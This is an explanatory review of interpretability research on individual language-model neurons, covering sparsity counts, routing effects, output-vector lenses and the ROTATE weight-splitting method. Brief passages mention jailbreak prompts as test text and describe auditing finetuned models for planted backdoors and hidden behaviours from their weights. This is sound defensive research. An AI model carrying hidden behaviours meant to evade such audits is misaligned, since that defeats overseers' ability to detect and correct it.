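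| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The share shows how selectively a model uses its neurons, but the number matters more to someone who wants to trace everything that contributes to one prediction.

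The allowance covers every token in the text, but few people need to follow everything, and a single behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found roughly 200 for subject–verb agreement. The counts also don't measure whether anyone can describe the neurons. A model could use very few neurons per token that are all baffling, or a great many that are each easy to describe. inneratom-ai's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, is therefore a stronger claim than these results support. The planned labelling study, which will test the 90%, will be more relevant to that claim.

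inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the allowance. So the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

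The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only Python code to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to respond only to Python, whatever else its weights would make it respond to. inneratom-ai checked this in two other mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, replaced the router in sorting the same tokens.

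A description of such a neuron can still be true, since the router is part of the model and the neuron fires only on inputs that reach it. But the description attributes the router's selection of inputs to the neuron. It isn't clear that the same thing happens in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai hasn't run the check there. Routing can't explain the results of the audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router.

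Mixture-of-experts models may also benefit from having more neurons. In dense models, the neuron that best detected a two-word phrase almost never had that phrase in its top example. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best neuron's top example contained the phrase for 20.1% of phrases. They suggest this is because such models have many more neurons, but they didn't separate that from the effect of routing.

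### Ordinary text and rare cases

Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people took up this kind of research largely to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour, but ordinary text contains few examples of it. The post proposes further tests on other kinds of text, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), system prompts, gibberish, odd tokens that make models malfunction, and invented patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

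The objection applies to all three of Goodfire's results. An average loss can hide severe damage on a few tokens. A mode that appears only in jailbreaks won't show up in a sample without them, and random text contains hardly any jailbreaks to test a description against. Goodfire has not replied to inneratom-ai's post, which invited the company to point out mistakes, or to this one.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, offers a way to make the dependence on text measurable. A neuron's response to a concept is an average over some population of inputs, so Wilam specifies that population in advance. The work uses Python code and OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained to write code. To measure a neuron's response to `for` loops, a program generates three sets of prompts:

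- Set A contains real `for` loops.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code.

Names, nesting, length and nearby code vary at the rates found in a large collection of Python files. With μ₀ and σ₀ as the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation x on set C, the response is

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

response = average z over A − average z over B

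If the activation averages 3.0 on set A and 1.4 on set B, and σ₀ is 0.8, the response is 2, meaning the neuron's average activation is two of its ordinary standard deviations higher for the loop than for the word alone. Wilam then generates all the prompts again to see how much the responses change by chance. Changing the proportions of the surrounding features, such as nesting, moved the responses by a median of 2.34 times as much as generating new prompts did. So even within Python, the choice of text affects which neurons appear to respond to a concept, and by how much.

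*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also provides some direct evidence about safety. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top passages and by what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, such as backdoors, that researchers had finetuned into models. This partly answers the objection, since the neurons remained useful on text that matters for safety, but problems that nobody planted may be harder to find.

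### Roles instead of topics

Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They therefore focus on describing a neuron's function and treat the similarity of the texts that excite it as secondary. For example, the neuron in the table of passages would seem impossible to describe if one sorted its recipes, court reports and timetables by topic, but those three have one role.

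It doesn't change the conclusion for every neuron. InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 would probably still have at least two modes, one driven by eyes and whiskers and another by parts of cars. Tracing the causes keeps the count from becoming trivial. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down, so if only its direct output counted, every pole would have exactly one role by definition.

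Counting a neuron's roles still requires judgment, but researchers now have to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode, rather than whether court reports and recipes are related. This is an improvement because they can measure the similarity of subcircuits and test a grouping by intervening on the model, whereas people can find a link between almost any two topics.

A neuron's roles are a better guide than its topics to what happens when the neuron is removed. Anyone using the neuron as a detector also needs to know its topics, because a neuron with a single role can still fire on both recipes and court reports. This doesn't necessarily limit the model, since its later layers can use other neurons to tell the two apart.

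## The Llama neuron that writes "John": descriptions from outputs and from weights

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model's output toward "John". Shone and Dunlap, who work at Anthropic, use this neuron to show what an input-based description can miss. Transluce's automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

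An output-based description specifies how a neuron's firing changes the model's output, but not when the neuron fires. For neuron 2760, the description "adds 'John'" fits both prompts, but someone who had only that description would have to guess whether the neuron also fires after "Elton" or "Pope".

### Reading an output vector

The simplest way to read a neuron's output vector, w_out, is to multiply it by the output matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. This is called vocabulary projection:

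scores = W_U · LayerNorm(w_out)

W_U is the output matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies to the stream just before that matrix. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

The sign of the activation matters here. In this made-up example, the stream has two numbers, w_out is (−2, 1), and we leave out LayerNorm:

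| Token | Its weights in the output matrix | Score for w_out | Effect at activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1.5, −0.5) | −3.5 | +7 |
| Paul | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | +1 |
| river | (−1, 1) | 3 | −6 |

The top token on the list for w_out is "river", but neuron 2760 promotes "John" because its activation is usually negative. According to Shone and Dunlap, its activation is always negative while its gate is open (w_gate·x is positive), so in practice the neuron adds −w_out.

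Vocabulary projection also ignores the layers after the neuron. Only a few layers follow layer 28 in a 32-layer model, but a neuron in layer 8 may act mostly through later neurons that respond to its output. Shone and Dunlap therefore read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which an Anthropic team introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

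A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when one number in the stream at layer ℓ changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. To read a vector h at layer ℓ, we multiply it by J_ℓ and then continue as in vocabulary projection:

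scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Because the J-lens also counts later tokens, it can detect a word that the model might output several tokens from now.

The average separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one text. Suppose adding a little of the vector raises "John" by 1 on each of the thousand prompts and raises "Ripper" by 20 on ten of them. The averages are 1 and 0.2, so "John" ranks higher.

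The J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the article describes extensions for longer words and phrases. Its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. It also uses slopes, which describe small changes exactly but may be inaccurate for the large change a strongly firing neuron makes.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions with erratic slopes. The original method gives these positions the same weight as the others. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns a weight for each cluster. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The new lens finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original method does.

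### Neurons judged by what they add

Shone and Dunlap used output vectors to re-examine three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

On the first objection, all the earlier evidence that neurons fire on unrelated inputs is compatible with the finding that they add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Neuron 2760, for example, fires on two unrelated topics but adds one word.

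The result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. If a neuron's positive activations added "river" and its negative ones added "John", this measure wouldn't count it as mixed, because it would never add both at once. The J-lens may also miss outputs that don't correspond to words. For example, a neuron that counted sentences might not promote any particular token.

On the second objection, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One reason to expect this is that a vector added in layer 12 is still part of the stream at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. But the meaning can't be equally easy to read in every layer. The J-lens was needed because plain vocabulary projection gives uninterpretable readings in earlier layers. A neuron's output could still have a stable effect on later layers before it has an obvious link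 to a word.

The third objection was partly right. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still understand how the model recalls it. This is consistent with the six-neuron community behind "an", where removing any one neuron did little damage but each had an understandable role.

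In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. They also steered a model's behaviour by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, and these vectors worked about as well as those from trained methods.

### Testing both sides of a description

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One component they examined fires on phrases about business and competition, such as "a full out bidding war", and its vocabulary projection contains many words for war in several languages. The inputs alone suggest "bidding and offers", and the output alone suggests "war". Together they suggest that the component promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" and "culture war".

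The researchers tested 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, along with thousands of sparse autoencoder features from three other models. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- The texts that activate the component most.
- The 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection.
- The tokens whose scores change most when the researchers hold the component at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages.

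The last two methods both concern outputs, but they can give different results because vocabulary projection measures only the component's direct effect on the scores, while the third method involves running the model and includes everything later layers do in response.

In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. The test is lenient because an irrelevant description would pass about half the time.

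In the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that" while the researchers held the component's activation at each of four values, two positive and two negative. They chose the values so that each component changed the model's predictions by similar amounts. They did the same with two random components, and a judge then tried to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

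Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. In Gemma 2 2B, the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on each test. Transluce's descriptions were the exception, with the highest score on the input test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this is because Transluce had optimized them to describe what activates a neuron.

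A combined description should do reasonably well on two tests if each half fits one of them. The improvement in Gemma is more interesting because the combined descriptions also beat each single-method description on the test that suits it. Information about what a component promotes can apparently help a language model identify what the component's top examples have in common. A person looking at prompts about passwords and Gospels would probably also find the connection sooner after seeing "John".

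The output test forces a component to stay active on every token, including in texts where it would otherwise never fire. That's appropriate for steering the model, but it doesn't show how much the component matters in ordinary use.

### Splitting a neuron without running the model

Vocabulary projection is also a way of reading weights. Weights past the first layer were hard to read mainly because they connected to unnamed units, but each score in the projection belongs to a known token. A neuron's two input vectors are in the same stream as its output vector, so we can project them too. This gives a rough idea of which words would make the neuron fire if they were already present in the stream.

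A mixed neuron's projection contains several concepts, so its list of top tokens may look like noise. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE that splits a weight vector into parts, each with a clearer list. ROTATE finds these parts using only the model's weights, without running the model on text.

ROTATE decides how clear a list is by measuring kurtosis, a standard statistic for how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

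Kurt(z) = average of (zᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z is the list of token scores, μ is its average and σ its standard deviation. The fourth power gives extreme scores far more influence than ordinary ones. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, we get the following:

| Token scores | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens at 10, the rest at 0 | 1 |
| A bell curve | 3 |
| 20 tokens at 10, the rest at 0 | 48 |
| 10 tokens at 10, the rest at 0 | 98 |
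| 1 token at 10, the rest at 0 | 998 |

A neuron that promotes ten words for dogs and ten words for bridges has a kurtosis of 48, while a part that promotes only the dog words has a kurtosis of 98. So a search for higher kurtosis tends to separate the two groups. The danger is that the highest score, in the last row, goes to a vector that promotes a single token, even if that token isn't a useful concept.

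As evidence that kurtosis tracks clear meanings, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier researchers had identified as "concept vectors" in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This evidence is not fully independent, because concept vectors are distinguished partly by their coherent vocabulary projections. Avrahamy and colleagues also followed another OLMo model through training. Kurtosis rose sharply early on, mainly in the middle and final layers, so it reflects something the model learned.

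ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v = Rw that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

U is the output matrix. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises a v that points away from w. R is a reflection, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. It's defined by a single vector h:

R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

For Llama, the search therefore has to adjust only the 4,096 numbers in h, even though R itself has almost 17 million entries.

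The choice of λ determines whether the search finds a part of the neuron. Let the dog and bridge directions be perpendicular and equally strong, so that each has a cosine of 0.71 with the neuron. We can compare them with an unrelated direction that has a kurtosis of 200:

| Candidate | Kurtosis | Cosine with w | L, λ = 0.1 | L, λ = 0.5 | L, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole neuron | 48 | 1 | −0.39 | −1.95 | −7.78 |
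| The dog part | 98 | 0.71 | −0.17 | −2.00 | −8.90 |
| An unrelated direction | 200 | 0 | 0.47 | −1.65 | −9.61 |

The search selects the direction with the lowest value. It keeps the neuron whole when λ is small, but when λ is large it moves away from the neuron entirely, to a direction with a cleaner list. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their settings on a separate group of neurons.

One search gives one part, which they call a vocabulary channel, and repeating it tends to give the same part again. So after each search, ROTATE masks the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis, which are those whose scores satisfy

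|zᵢ − μ| > kσ

where k is a chosen cut-off. With the dog words out of the way, the next search has to find something else, such as the bridges. ROTATE also masks known "glitch tokens", which the model rarely met in training. Their unusual weights can attract the search for reasons that have nothing to do with the neuron.

After 50 rounds, the channels together could rebuild the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The researchers chose the number 50, so it isn't a count of the neuron's meanings.

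### Do the parts match what the neuron does?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. They chose layers where the residual stream lines up well with the vocabulary. For the input side, they split each neuron's gate vector.

They had a language model describe each channel, then used another prompt to generate 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the texts that fitted. Their second test, which they call completeness, used texts that strongly activated the neuron. For each text, a judge saw five channel descriptions, four of them from other neurons, and had to pick the one that best matched.

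For comparison, the researchers used the features from existing sparse autoencoders that aligned best with the neuron's weights. The ranges below cover two ways of describing these features.

| Layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, learned features | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40–0.41 |
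| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.49 |

The random baseline was 0.17 to 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. ROTATE did better than the learned features in every layer, but over half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because they learned to rebuild the residual stream rather than to split individual neurons. Two simpler ways of splitting the weights scored at or below chance in Gemma. One repeatedly took the top tokens from the projection and masked them, and the other used a standard statistical method for separating mixed signals.

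To test whether a channel causes the neuron to fire, the researchers removed it from the weights:

w_ablated = w − (w·v)v

where v has length 1. Take a neuron with w = 3v₁ + 4v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, and an input that measures 2 along v₁ and 0.1 along v₂. The neuron's reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.4. Without v₁ it is 0.4, and without v₂ it is 6.

The real neurons behaved in much the same way. For each neuron, the researchers took the 1,000 examples that activated it most and matched each one to the channel it lined up with best. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Some drop was inevitable because they had picked the channel that the input matched most closely, but the procedure didn't guarantee that the drop would be so large or that removing other channels would have so little effect.

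Output vectors need a different test, because the neuron adds all of its output at once. The researchers inserted the vector into a prompt whose examples repeat a word, which leads the model to put the vector's content into words. Removing a channel from the vector reduced the frequency of that channel's top 50 tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised the frequency of those tokens by 14% to 24% on average, though the results varied widely. A neuron's output vector can therefore contain several separable groups of words. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shone and Dunlap's 1%, since groups such as "dog" and "puppy" can be related but still separable.

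### From channels to descriptions

A list of 50 channels is too long to serve as a description, so Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model combine the first 25 from each of the two input vectors into one description for positive activations and one for negative. They compared these with two other kinds of description on 150 Llama neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22. One kind was Transluce's, and the other came from a language model that was given 20 top examples and the neuron's own vocabulary projections.

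A judge saw two descriptions of the neuron and a text that activated it, and chose the description that better explained the activation. Each comparison ran a second time with the descriptions in reverse order, and counted as a tie if the judge changed its answer. Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as the others. On examples ranked 100th to 500th, they won 63% to 69% of comparisons with Transluce's descriptions. On the 100 strongest examples from The Pile, they nearly tied with the descriptions that combined examples and projections.

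This pattern makes sense, because a description written from the top examples should do best on the top examples, while the weights aren't tied to any part of the activation range. But even the 500th strongest activation among two million tokens is in the top 0.025%, so these results provide little evidence about weak activations.

The test also favors broad descriptions, because the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron. A description assembled from 50 channels is likely to be broad, and the comparison doesn't show how much of ROTATE's lead comes from that breadth.

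ROTATE doesn't need data to split a neuron into channels, but it does use data to describe them. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw each channel's top 50 tokens and its top-activating examples from The Pile. A neuron's description therefore still depends partly on which texts the researchers used. The evidence comes from a few layers in two models from 2024. ROTATE beat the random baseline in other layers too, but its advantage was greatest in the middle and later ones, where the residual stream is closest to the vocabulary.

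### Splitting weights without starting from neurons

ROTATE takes the neuron as given and divides it. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods from 2025 and 2026, instead looks for parts in the weights as a whole. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights, and pushes each part to read or write very few directions. It also pushes the model to give nearly the same answer as the original on any input when only a few parts are used.

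A part can cover several neurons or a fraction of one. If two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂, a single part that reads x₁ + x₂ can account for both. If one neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the two inputs are never active together, two parts can share the neuron, one for each input. Linsefors's argument against superposition in MLP neurons relied partly on VPD, a method of this kind.

Unlike ROTATE, these methods must run the model to find out which parts are needed for each input, so their results depend on the choice of text. Someone also still has to name each part by describing its inputs, its outputs or its connections to parts that already have names.

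### When the kinds of evidence differ

Running a model on text is the only way to find out which inputs occur and how often. The OLMo neuron that promotes "again" usually has a negative activation on real text, and no projection of the weights could have shown this, because the weights don't record how often any input occurs.

Predicting the effect of removing or strengthening a neuron requires knowing its outputs. A description such as "bidding and offers" might be accurate about when a component fires, yet someone who strengthened the component would expect text about auctions and get text about war. Outputs can also suggest activating inputs that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions to write texts for "dead" autoencoder features in Gemma 2, which nobody had seen fire, and some of the texts activated these features.

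The weights determine how a neuron responds even to inputs that nobody has thought to try. Examining them is most useful when someone may have trained a hidden behaviour into a model, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't collect examples of it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron in the original, and used this to build auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. A change in the weights can show an auditor where to look, but the auditor still has to run the model to see what the change does.
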